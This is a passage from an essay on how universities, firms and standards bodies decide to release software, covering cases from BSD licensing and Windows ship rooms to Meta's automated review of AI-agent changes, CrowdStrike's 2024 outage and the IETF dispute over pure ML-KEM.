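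In June 1993 the university sued USL in turn, for using Berkeley's code in System V without the credit that the licence required. It estimated that about half of System V at the time was Berkeley's work. Novell, which had just bought USL, had little interest in fighting the case, and the two sides settled early in 1994. By McKusick's count, the university removed three of 18,000 files, made small changes to others and added USL's copyright notice to about seventy, which remained free to copy. In return, USL promised not to sue anyone who built on the corrected version, 4.4BSD-Lite. BSDI and the volunteer projects NetBSD and FreeBSD, which had all started from Networking Release 2, had to start again from the new files and merge their own work back in.

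In 1991 the administration asked the right question, whether the release contained third-party code, and the answer it got was almost entirely correct. Nearly two years of litigation still followed, and Bostic and McKusick had to write several hundred pages of material for it themselves. This history gives technology transfer offices a good reason to ask about third-party code before a release, and it may give researchers an equally good reason to write everything from scratch.

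### Funders, journals and conferences

Outsiders now press researchers to release code more often than they try to stop them. NASA's science directorate adopted a policy in 2022 that the researchers it funds should make the software behind a peer-reviewed paper public by the time the paper appears, unless a law or other restriction prevents it. MIT requires authors to show that their sponsor consents to an open licence, and a sponsor that requires openness has already consented.

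Journals also set conditions, but some enforce them more strictly than others. *Science* has required authors since 2011 to supply code on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Journal Policy Effectiveness for Computational Reproducibility*, tested the rule by asking for the data and code behind 204 papers published after it took effect. They obtained the materials for 44 per cent and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26 per cent. The American Economic Association has had a data editor check authors' data and code before publication since 2019, so an author who sends nothing risks losing the publication.

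Computer science conferences have mostly chosen a gentler approach called artifact evaluation, which began at a software engineering conference in 2011. Authors may submit their code, usually after their paper has been accepted. A separate committee, often made up of graduate students and recent graduates, then tries to install and run it. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many of these conferences, awards badges for code that is publicly available, for code that works as described and for results that somebody else has reproduced. Failing the check usually doesn't stop a paper from being published, which makes authors more willing to take part. But because the check is usually voluntary, those with the worst code can stay away.

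### How often the code is there, and runs

The best-known measurement, now dated, is Collberg and Proebsting's *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016). From 601 computer science papers, they selected the 402 whose results depended on code and whose authors they could fairly ask for it. They searched the papers and the web for the code, then wrote to the authors, but got none for 176 papers. They could build the programs behind 32 per cent of the 402 within half an hour, and 48 per cent in total with more time. Building a program means only turning its source code into something a machine can run, and the study did not test whether the results were right.

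Later studies ran the code. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Study on Research Code Quality and Execution*, ran more than 9,000 files in R, a language for statistics, that researchers had deposited with their data at Harvard's Dataverse archive. On the first attempt, 74 per cent stopped with an error. After an automatic clean-up of common faults, 56 per cent still did. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks from Biomedical Publications*, tested notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output. They installed everything needed for 10,388 notebooks. Of those, 1,203 ran without error, including 879 that gave the same results as the original.

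The failures in these two studies show that most of the code was never in a state that a release manager would have approved, but they don't show that the findings are wrong. Old code often breaks because the libraries it uses have changed, or because it looks for a file in a folder on the author's own computer. In both studies the researchers had already chosen to publish their code, which very few do in medicine. *Prevalence and Predictors of Data and Code Sharing in the Medical and Health Sciences* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier surveys and estimated that fewer than one article in 200 since 2016 had shared its code publicly.

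### Criticism without a duty to reply

Publishing code lets strangers find its faults, and scientists expect them to look. But by then the author has usually been rewarded with a publication and the degree or grant that followed, and the student who understood the program may have left. A journal can demand a correction if an error undermines the paper's conclusions, but nobody is responsible for ruling on ordinary bugs. Berkeley's programmers sometimes responded to critics who had no power over them. David Kashtan of the Stanford Research Institute published tests in which Berkeley Unix performed poorly compared with VMS, the rival system for the same computer. Joy, who had a reputation to defend and a DARPA contract, put his plans aside, spent weeks speeding up the kernel and wrote a paper in reply.

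Collberg and Proebsting began their study after failing to get the code for a security technique in a published paper, which they believed they could defeat. They asked the paper's authors, at another American university, and got no answer. They then tried to rebuild the system from the paper, but it left out too much. Finally, they requested the code under the state's open records law, and the university did not produce it. They proposed that each paper state whether its authors will share the code and for how long they will support it. This would not oblige anyone to share.

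### Bernstein's request

The United States government once claimed the power to decide whether a university researcher could release code. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code. He asked the State Department whether he needed permission. It replied that Snuffle was a munition under the export rules, so he would need a licence, and that putting the code on the internet counted as exporting it. The government worried that foreigners might use strong encryption to keep secrets from American intelligence agencies, so the program's quality mattered only because a better one would be more dangerous.

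Bernstein sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, which let people print code in a book but required a licence to post the same code online. Patel ruled against those rules too.

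A federal appeals court agreed with her in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that the rules did not guarantee prompt court review. The government replied that, because a computer can run source code, it was regulating what the code could do and not the ideas in it. That distinction is harder to dismiss for a program than for an essay, and the dissenting judge accepted much of it.

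The appeals court withdrew its decision a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption code if they notified the government. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, in a suit by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who had wanted to post encryption programs on his course website.

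## Who decides in a firm?

A firm usually owns the code its employees write, so it can skip most of the questions a university's licensing office has to ask. It still has to decide whether the product is ready to ship, which for most commercial software means giving customers a working program without its source. It also has to decide whether to publish the source code for anyone to copy and change. Different people usually make these two decisions, on different grounds, and a firm can ship a program to a billion users without ever considering publishing the source.

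### A meeting and a date

Makers of software that customers install themselves have traditionally held go/no-go meetings, in which managers weigh the known bugs against the planned release date. *Endgame* (Gertz, 2007) describes Shiproom, the meeting Microsoft held for Visual Studio, its set of tools for programmers. Each product unit sent a representative, and a core group who had shipped products before led the discussion.

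About two months before the release date, the units began to "raise the bar", fixing fewer and fewer of the bugs they found. They left unfixed those that no customer would realistically encounter. The bar rose every week until a unit needed the division's permission to fix anything. Its representative had to explain how a customer would run into the bug, what the fix changed and how the unit had tested it, and the other representatives questioned whether the fix was worth the risk. By then they cared mainly about whether the product's main uses worked, whether a bug could destroy data, and whether the product was secure and met its legal obligations.

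A firm may spend a meeting turning down repairs because a fix can do more harm than the bug. Gertz gives the example of a program that wastes two bytes of memory whenever somebody opens a document. No customer will ever notice, but the fix might break something else, and a partner whose own product depends on the new version loses money if that version is late.

At Microsoft, more levels of management helped decide which Windows bugs to fix as a release deadline approached. According to Chen, in *Windows Confidential*, a column by a Microsoft programmer, the owners of each feature decided at first, then team managers, group managers and finally the Windows Ship Room joined in. Old bugs were harder to get fixed than new ones, because other programs might have come to depend on the faulty behaviour. After one prerelease of Windows 8, the people who ran the Ship Room found from their records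 that they had accepted every fix brought to them, so they suspended it for a while. Chen concludes that it had added nothing, but it may have helped indirectly if the lower levels chose fixes carefully because they expected to have to defend them.

In the last days before a release, a firm accepts almost no changes. Microsoft's *Thinking about Last Checkin Chicken* describes a stage at which the team considers two or three bugs a day across all of Windows and declines to fix most of them.

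A leak in February 2000 showed how many faults managers may knowingly accept. Microsoft had declared the Windows 2000 code final in December, but days before the launch an internal memo told programmers that customers did not want products "with over 63,000 potential known defects", as BetaNews' *Microsoft Rushing to Clean Up the Code* (2000) reported. The Register's *Bugs, Gartner and Dell rain on Win2k's parade* (2000) called the 63,000 figure severely misleading, since much of the list concerned code that worked, though less elegantly than Microsoft wanted. The memo included an estimate that about 28,000 of the entries might cause problems. The Register thought that normal for a program of this size, and it probably was.

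Microsoft later relied more on measurement. It tracked calls to customer support and the share of users who would recommend Windows, according to its *Windows 10 quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). Under the shipping rule in Microsoft's *Data insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (2019), an update's quality metrics must at least match those of the previous release. Averages like these offer little protection against rare disasters. In October 2018 Microsoft withdrew a Windows update within days because the update had deleted the Documents folders of a small percentage of users, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains how it will improve quality assurance*.

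### Deployment without a meeting

A firm that runs its software on its own servers can change it at any time, and many such firms no longer hold a meeting to approve releases. In continuous deployment, small changes go live as soon as they pass review and automated tests. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes the practice at Facebook and at OANDA, a much smaller firm that runs a currency-trading service. At both firms, the programmer who wrote a change decided when it was ready and was on call if it failed. Neither had a separate testing department, though a release team could still send a faulty change back.

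Each Facebook programmer released an average of 3.5 updates a week, averaging 92 lines each. Between 2008 and 2014 the number of programmers grew twentyfold, yet the number of critical failures stayed almost constant as deployments increased. Several of the paper's authors worked at the two firms. They claim only that continuous deployment did not stop Facebook from growing, since pay, morale and other factors also affect programmers' productivity.

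By its own account, Facebook for years updated its main website three times a day with changes that engineers had requested individually, and once a week with everything else, which by 2016 could mean 10,000 changes at once. Over the following year it moved to releasing batches of tens to hundreds of changes every few hours. A batch goes first to Facebook's employees, then to 2 per cent of the site's production servers and then to all of them, and an emergency button can stop it along the way. Engineers can also install a new feature switched off and turn it on later, so the code is already in operation when somebody decides whether users will see the feature. Facebook kept weekly releases for its phone apps, because it does not control phones as it controls its own servers.

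Instagram, which Facebook owns, deployed its server code 30 to 50 times a day, usually with no human involvement. Many firms have not gone that far. In the survey behind *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (2018), 37 per cent of respondents said they automatically deployed their applications at least once a day.

Managers in these firms have less say over each change, but they decide whether programmers keep that authority. When executives with a business background took over at OANDA in 2012, deployments fell by 23 per cent, although the engineering team stayed largely the same. After a fault cost OANDA a significant sum within seconds, senior managers at first wanted more approvals and a traditional testing department. An investigation found that the tests had caught the fault, but the programmers had ignored the warning because the tests gave so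 many false alarms. The engineers persuaded the managers to improve the tests instead.

Customers can also refuse updates. Several banks ran OANDA's software on their own machines and did not allow continuous updates. Bugs that annoyed the banks' clients went unfixed for many months, and each update contained thousands of changes, which made the cause of a failure harder to find.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Facebook's parent company handles the last step of a release. Every change to code or settings has to pass automated health checks as it spreads across the machines. The checks compare, for instance, the error rate on machines that have the change with the rate on machines that don't, and on most systems a bad result automatically restores the old version. In a year Meta cut the share of false alarms from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. The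 team that owns each service can write its own checks, but most teams never changed the default one. Whoever sets that default may therefore have more influence than any manager over which changes stay live.

### When an AI agent writes the change

AI has put pressure on the merge, the step before deployment. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per programmer at Meta rose by 51 per cent in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of the increase. Programmers could not review all the changes in time, so Meta introduced RADAR, a system that reviews low-risk changes and merges some of them without human review.

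RADAR first checks where a change comes from. An AI agent working from standing instructions qualifies only if those instructions have produced no production incidents in the previous 60 days and few changes that people later reversed. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model checks the code for risks such as security holes. If the change passes everything, RADAR merges it after a delay in which a person can still object. For code that people write, the default limits are stricter and admit only the 5 per cent of changes with the lowest estimated risk. Each part of the company can set its own limits.

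By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The merged changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. RADAR picks the changes that look safest, so a large difference was to be expected, and we can't infer from it whether human reviewers would have done better or worse on the same changes. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

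An AI agent at Meta can now write a change that RADAR merges and that passes the health checks, without anyone approving that particular change. People decide beforehand, when they approve the agent's instructions and set the thresholds.

In March 2026 Amazon instead began to require a senior engineer's sign-off on changes that junior and mid-level engineers make with AI help. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. That month Amazon's shopping site and app had been down for nearly six hours, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. A code error caused the outage, but that does not establish that an AI tool made the error. Amazon's response resembles what OANDA's managers first wanted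 after their own expensive failure.

### The update that did not count as a release

These checks apply only to changes that a firm classes as needing them. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. In July 2024 CrowdStrike had two routes for updates. It tested new versions of the program extensively and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files describing the suspicious behaviour to look for went out several times a day, after an automatic check, to all customers at once, whichever version of the program they had chosen.

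On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out such a file. It made Falcon look for a twenty-first value in a list for which the program supplied only twenty. Falcon read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike later found that its automatic check had missed the mismatch because the check was also written as if there were twenty-one values. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but according to KL and colleagues it had by then crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals. Many of the machines would not start until somebody deleted the file by hand.

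CrowdStrike did not classify what it released that morning as software. Its program had passed Microsoft's certification tests for Windows drivers, but those tests did not cover the data files. CrowdStrike sent these files out quickly because attackers change their methods daily and a slow update leaves customers exposed. But machines crashed soon after they received the file, so an hour's trial on a small group would probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since begun sending these files out in stages and letting customers control when they arrive. Delta Air Lines sued over losses it put at about 500 million dollars, saying it had received the file despite turning off automatic updates. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let the main claims go ahead.

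Meta had learned something similar three years earlier, when a routine change to network settings made all its services unreachable for six hours. Savor and colleagues had already noted that Facebook had trouble with settings changes, partly because they affected several teams at once and nobody vetted them properly. The current health checks treat settings and code alike. Even so, a check during rollout can miss a fault that appears only later. Microsoft (2026) attributed the 12 November 2026 failure of its email service, Exchange Online, to a hidden Windows defect that surfaced only when maintenance, redirected traffic and the busiest hours in North America coincided.

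### Publishing the source code

Publishing source code takes much longer, and some of the people who approve it are lawyers. *What to Share, When, and Where* (Linåker and Regnell, 2022) summarises one of the best-documented procedures, that of Sony Mobile, which made phones based on the open-source Android system.

An employee who wants to publish code fills in a standard request, which includes the size of the contribution. The employee's immediate manager decides on trivial contributions, such as a bug fix for an existing project. A governance board with members from law, product development and user experience decides on new features for existing projects, new projects and anything that contains important patents. An employee would need one manager's consent to send a fix like Nadia's to another project's password library, but the board's consent to publish Passcheck as a new project.

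For each larger request, Sony Mobile then investigates who holds rights in the code, much as a university's licensing office does. Patents need separate thought because several common open-source licences also grant users rights to the patents that cover the contributed code. A firm that publishes under one of these licences may give away an invention it meant to charge for.

Security reviewers at firms that publish code look for passwords, keys and private data that programmers have left in it, because one oversight can expose more than the code itself. In 2023, for example, the security company Wiz found that Microsoft researchers sharing AI training material on GitHub had included a link that gave access to far more storage than they intended. The link exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including more than 30,000 internal messages.

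Sony Mobile's board also considers what the code is worth to the business. *Motivating the Contributions* (Linåker, Munir and colleagues, 2022) turned the firm's practice into a model that rates code by how much the firm profits from it and by how hard the technology is for others to acquire and for the firm to control. Under the model, code that scores high on both should be split up. Sony Mobile did this with its cameras when it published a general framework for handling media but kept the camera features that set its phones apart. If it had waited, a competitor's framework might have become the standard, and Sony Mobile would have had to adapt to it or maintain its own alone.

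The board then decides whether to publish, where and when. For some projects it gives permission in advance. At Sony Mobile, developers could contribute small and medium changes to Jenkins and Gerrit, tools for building and reviewing software, without asking each time, because the company did not think these tools gave it an edge over competitors.

Linåker and colleagues, one of whom worked at Sony Mobile, tested their model in discussions with four Sony Mobile experts and with people at three other firms. The discussions suggest that managers find the model a sensible way to discuss the decision, but hardly suggest that it leads to better decisions. Linåker and Regnell later interviewed 20 people in three organisations and found a longer list of motives, including reputation and influence over suppliers. The interviewees worried about risks such as losing control of the code and attracting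 bad publicity.

### Is profit the only criterion?

Kesan and Shah thought that managers in firms decide mainly by profit. The Sony Mobile model directly supports this view, since one of its scales measures profit. The stronger claim that only profit counts is harder to defend. Meta keeps RADAR away from open-source code and from code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting, because it thinks these need human judgement. It does this even though human review is slower and the purpose of the RADAR paper is to save reviewers' time.

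In some industries, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it can deploy software. American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes in which its flight-control software had pushed the nose down. Boeing rewrote the software but could not put the new version into service until the Federal Aviation Administration approved it in November 2020, even though the grounding was expensive.

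The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 extended this kind of control to ordinary software. It covers most software and connected devices that firms sell in the EU. From 11 December 2027, makers must assess the security risks of each product, ship it with secure default settings and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Subject to the risk assessment, they may not sell a product with a vulnerability that they know attackers could exploit. Most makers assess their own products, but certain types, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. The highest fine is 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

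A go/no-go meeting under the Act could still accept thousands of cosmetic bugs, as Microsoft did with Windows 2000, but not weigh a known, exploitable hole against the launch date in the same way. The Act also has a rule for the question that caught CrowdStrike out. Whatever the firm calls an update, it needs a new assessment if it changes the product's purpose or affects whether the product meets the security requirements. A simple security fix normally does not need one. Websites that are not part of a product fall outside the Act, so much of Facebook's continuous deployment will continue as before.

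Software licences usually exclude most claims for damage, but a separate European directive, which countries must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for harm from a defect without proving negligence. The harm can include the loss of private data, so a user who lost family documents to an update like the one of October 2018 might have a claim.

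Profit is not the criterion for release under these rules, because firms do not choose the standard, though they may obey it only because fines and lawsuits cost money. Boeing's managers could not decide that an unapproved version was good enough and pay for the consequences later, and nobody could have worked out in advance from profit alone which version they would be allowed to fly.

### How criticism gets in

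The people who decide what a firm releases see most customers only as statistics. Microsoft counted support calls, and individual callers were not entitled to an answer about what would ship. Large customers can write their conditions into a contract, as OANDA's banks did.

People who find security flaws have more influence because they can publish them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many firms' products, generally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes whether or not a fix exists. In January 2015 it described a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to fix it, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. Google argued that without a deadline, firms leave flaws unfixed for years. Both had a point, but the deadline means that outsiders with no vote in the Ship Room can affect when Microsoft releases a fix.

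The Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this a duty for firms that sell software in Europe. They must have a policy for handling reports and publish a contact address for them, so Nadia would know where to write if a firm sold Passcheck there. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

The fullest recent example of a firm giving way to critics is Microsoft's handling of Recall, a Windows feature it announced on 20 May 2024 for a new range of laptops. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds and let users search everything they had seen. Earlier that month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft nevertheless planned to ship Recall on 18 June, switched on by default, without first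 testing it with the volunteers who normally try new versions of Windows.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, tried an early copy. He found that Recall kept the text from its screenshots in a readable database, which malicious software on the laptop could copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a small program that did so. The press took up the story, and Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft what safeguards it had. On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that users would have to prove their identity to search it. Six days later it took Recall out of the launch.

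Microsoft then redesigned it, and in September described a version that encrypted the pictures, processed them in a protected part of the computer's memory and was designed to leave out passwords and card numbers. Users could also remove the feature entirely. Volunteers began testing it in November, and general release started on 25 April 2025, ten months late.

It is hard to say which critics influenced Microsoft most. On the day the firm postponed Recall, its president, Brad Smith, was answering questions from a committee of the United States Congress about earlier security failures, so it had unusually strong reasons to listen. Microsoft made every decision itself and had no obligation to reply to Beaumont. In May 2025 the developers of Signal, a private messaging app, complained that Microsoft still gave them no proper way to keep conversations out of Recall's screenshots. They blocked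 Recall by marking the app's window with a setting meant to stop people from copying films.

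## Who decides in a standards body?

Microsoft could take Recall out of its laptops because it controlled the code, but a standards body has to wait for other people to act on its texts. In July 2026, for example, the IETF published a revision of TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, as RFC 9846 in its "Request for Comments" series. Two months later, the makers of wolfSSL, a library that handles TLS for other programs, were still adapting their code, according to *Bringing wolfSSL in line with RFC 9846* (Ishikiriyama, 2026). The revision turns some advice into requirements, but old and new software still work together, so a firm that ignores it may see no ill effects for years.

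To help programmers follow the standards, W3C's groups and the browser makers share a large collection of tests that anyone can run against a browser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a United States government agency, publishes test values that laboratories use to check encryption products. Programmers can still implement a sound standard badly. The IETF's heartbeat extension to TLS was harmless as specified, but one library's code for it was dangerous.

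A voluntary standard can become nearly compulsory when another institution refers to it. American federal agencies must follow many of NIST's standards, so firms that sell to them must too. On 19 November 2026, NIST announced that it would revise its TLS guidelines to match RFC 9846 and change "should" to "may" in its advice on supporting the older TLS 1.2 (NIST, 2026).

Besides the IETF, W3C and NIST, this comparison includes the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards.

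| | IETF | W3C | ISO/IEC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone | Member organisations and invited experts | National standards bodies | Staff; anyone may comment on drafts |
| Who decides | Chairs judge consensus, then a steering group votes | The working group, after a review by members; a council rules on objections | National bodies, by ballot | The agency |
| Is working code required? | Only for the highest grade of standard | Evidence of it, before the final stage | No | In its competitions |
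| Where appeals end | Internet Architecture Board | A vote of the members | The management boards of ISO and IEC | No formal appeal |

### A draft at the IETF

*The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), usually cited as RFC 2026, set out the IETF's basic rules. Later documents amended them, and a draft by Salz and Bradner (2026) would replace RFC 2026 and six of those documents with a single text.

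A disputed proposal about TLS shows how the steps work. Two computers that open an encrypted TLS connection first have to agree on a secret key. The usual method relies on elliptic-curve mathematics, which a large quantum computer could break, so a spy could record traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. In August 2024 NIST published a method called ML-KEM that should resist quantum computers. A hybrid combines ML-KEM with the old method, so that an attacker has to break both. Deirdre Connolly proposed a specification for using ML-KEM by itself in TLS, called pure ML-KEM.

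Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, as Connolly did. It has no official standing and expires after six months unless the author updates it. A working group may then adopt the draft, after which its editors have to write what the group agrees on. The chairs of the TLS group asked its mailing list on 1 April 2025 whether to adopt Connolly's draft, and two weeks later they declared it adopted.

When the chairs think the text is finished, they hold a working group last call, a final request for objections. If they find consensus, the draft goes to the group's area director, and then to the whole IETF for another last call of at least two weeks. Specialists from other groups review it then. Melnikov (2026), in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, found the pure ML-KEM draft ready from a security reviewer's point of view and left the question of consensus to others.

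The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then votes. A committee of volunteers, most of them picked by lot, appoints the IESG's members, about fifteen area directors. Each director enters "Yes", "No Objection", "Discuss" or "Abstain". One "Discuss" holds up the document until the director who entered it is satisfied, and the group hardly ever overrides one. A standard also needs at least one "Yes", and a "Yes" or "No Objection" from two-thirds of the directors. An Informational document, which the IETF publishes without making it a standard, needs only one "Yes" and no "Discuss". Directors often attach comments to their votes. *Mahesh Jethanandani's No Objection on draft-ietf-tls-ecdhe-mlkem-03*, for example, comments on a related draft on hybrids.

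The IESG approved that hybrid draft as a Proposed Standard, although the working group had argued about which combinations to recommend. By mid-July it was with the editors who prepare RFCs, according to the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (2026).

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal within two months. The complaint goes first to the chairs, then to the area director, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee. The board may annul the steering group's decision but may not replace it with its own. If the complaint is that the rules themselves are unfair, it goes to the trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit organisation that supports the IETF.

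### Where the IETF requires running code

In 1992 David Clark, an early leader of the internet's design, gave the IETF its motto, "rough consensus and running code". The IETF still lists "prior implementation and testing" among the goals of its process. But a document can pass through all the steps above even if no one has written a program that follows it.

Under Bradner's rules, a Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation, though the steering group may ask for one if the specification affects the core of the internet. The next grade, Draft Standard, required at least two independent implementations, with separate code, that worked together. The highest grade, Internet Standard, also required wide and successful use.

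In 2011 RFC 6410, by Russ Housley, Dave Crocker and Eric Burger, merged the top two grades of standard into one, called Internet Standard. An Internet Standard now needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely deployed. It must not contain unused features that make it much more complicated, or known errors that would stop a new program from working with existing ones. If the technology involves patents, at least two users must have obtained licences separately.

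Working code is a condition for promotion beyond Proposed Standard, but many authors never ask for promotion. TLS 1.3 remained a Proposed Standard from 2018 until RFC 9846 replaced it, although billions of devices used it. Some working groups are stricter than the IETF as a whole. The one responsible for the protocol that routes traffic between networks has long asked for two implementations before it sends a document forward.

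### What counts as rough consensus

Under the IETF's 1998 guidelines for working groups, the dominant view should generally prevail, but arguing loudly or persistently does not make a view dominant. The chairs decide how much agreement is enough, though 51 per cent is too little and 99 per cent is more than enough. Groups have traditionally hummed for or against a proposal at meetings, because a hum gives a rough idea of support without a count.

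In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) argued that rough consensus depends on whether the group has considered and answered every objection. A hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. A group might also reach consensus with only five in favour, if the hundred against turned up to repeat a point it had already answered. Resnick worried that chairs were treating hums as votes and that majorities were winning without considering what the minority had said.

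This makes it harder to pack a meeting, but it leaves the chairs to decide what counts as an answer to an objection, which gives them a lot of discretion. An early reader complained in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that Resnick was proposing changes to existing practice while claiming only to clarify it. Resnick's text is Informational, while the 1998 guidelines are part of the rules, so a chair who follows the older wording breaks no rule.

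### The dispute over pure ML-KEM

The most persistent critic of the pure ML-KEM draft is Daniel Bernstein, a well-known cryptographer who sued the government over Snuffle in the 1990s. He and other opponents argue that keeping the old method adds almost no overhead and protects users if ML-KEM turns out to have a weakness. They cite the recent example of SIKE, another method in NIST's competition, which had survived more than four years of public study when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary processor.

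Supporters reply that governments and firms that follow NIST's rules want pure ML-KEM, and that one method is simpler to build and maintain than two. Programmers had already deployed it, and the IETF could at least attach warnings if it published the specification.

Wouters (2025), the area director responsible for the group, counted 30 participants in the adoption call, of whom 23 were in favour, 6 against and 1 undecided. One of the 23 was Filippo Valsorda, who had approved the fix to Go's password library. Wouters held that the chairs were right to find rough consensus. The opponents had not shown any known flaw in ML-KEM, and the draft would carry the label "not recommended". He also wrote that the reasons not to publish seemed to be "personal opinions of risk and trust". That is fair, but the supporters' confidence in ML-KEM is also an opinion about risk. Customer demand shows that the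 document would be useful, but does little to answer the objection that it would make customers less safe.

Wouters gave this judgement more than six months after Bernstein first complained. In June 2025 Wouters had declined to process a formal complaint from Bernstein because one paragraph refused the IETF the right to publish modified versions of it, a right contributors give the IETF in everything they submit. Bernstein appealed to the steering group (IESG) in August. The IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) denied the appeal on 1 October without ruling on whether consensus had existed. It also found that area directors may discuss an appeal in private if they publish the decision and the reasons.

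Bernstein appealed again within the fourteen days allowed. On 31 October the IESG (2025) decided that the remaining question deserved an answer and sent it to Wouters, who agreed with the chairs. Wouters had stayed out of the steering group's handling of both appeals, and area directors normally answer such questions. But Wouters had defended the adoption to Bernstein the day after it, so Bernstein had little reason to expect a different answer.

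After the draft's first last call, the working group's chairs reported in the IETF's *WG Last Call* discussion in December 2025 that they did not have consensus to publish it as it stood. A second call in February 2026 drew objections from 22 people, by Bernstein's count. Kobeissi (2026), a cryptographer, asked the chairs to treat one of these objections as blocking. David Adrian, a supporter of the draft, replied, "Rough consensus is not veto-based."

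The third call ran from 24 June to 8 July 2026, and by then people outside the working group had joined in. A subscriber to another mailing list wrote in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) that "room packing seems to be happening", and admitted to being part of it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, wants pure ML-KEM for government systems, and some critics distrust pure ML-KEM for that reason. Salz (2026) answered on the same list that chairs judge consensus and do not count votes. Salz had voted against adopting the draft in 2025, so this defence of the procedure is more useful than one from a supporter.

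On 19 July the group's co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads work on post-quantum cryptography at the European Commission, asked how they had arrived at this. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that rough consensus has no fixed threshold and that the chairs would not publish a more detailed analysis.

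Ivezic, a consultant who thinks the working group's result is defensible, criticises this refusal, and the criticism seems right. The 1998 guidelines would have let the chairs rely on their general impression, while Resnick's account would have required them to explain how they answered each objection, and the fraction would hardly have mattered. They published a fraction but gave no way to check it. A committee that counts only people with "demonstrated expertise" also has to say who judged that expertise, because otherwise a chair could get almost any result by changing who qualifies.

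According to Ivezic, the IAB answered one appeal in January 2026 and denied the latest on 30 June, and by 1 August nobody had appealed against the July declaration. The wider last call, opened by the IESG's *Last Call* notice, closed on 13 August. The IESG had still to vote, and anyone could appeal that decision too. A similar quarrel over ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum method for digital signatures, had already reached that stage. Danyliw (2026), the IETF's chair, confirmed that the IESG had received Bernstein's appeal of 19 May over the ML-DSA draft, and the IESG approved the draft as Informational on 8 July (*Document Action*, 2026).

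The critics have not stopped the pure ML-KEM draft, but their objections have led to changes. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had asked for a formal analysis, reported that a later version resolved the technical objections. The 20 July version explains that "not recommended" means the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, still expects readers to take any RFC as an endorsement.

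### Commercial interest and delay

Between 1993 and 2003, as firms came to depend on the internet, the IETF took longer and longer to finish its standards. In *Standard Setting Committees*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, the economist Timothy Simcoe asked whether commercial interests had caused the slowdown or the work had just become harder.

Simcoe modelled a committee whose members prefer different versions of a standard. Every member gains from having some standard, but each also gains from holding out for their preferred version, and the more money depends on the choice, the longer members have reason to hold out. To measure how much money was at stake in each IETF working group, Simcoe used the email addresses on its mailing list to count how many people wrote from companies.

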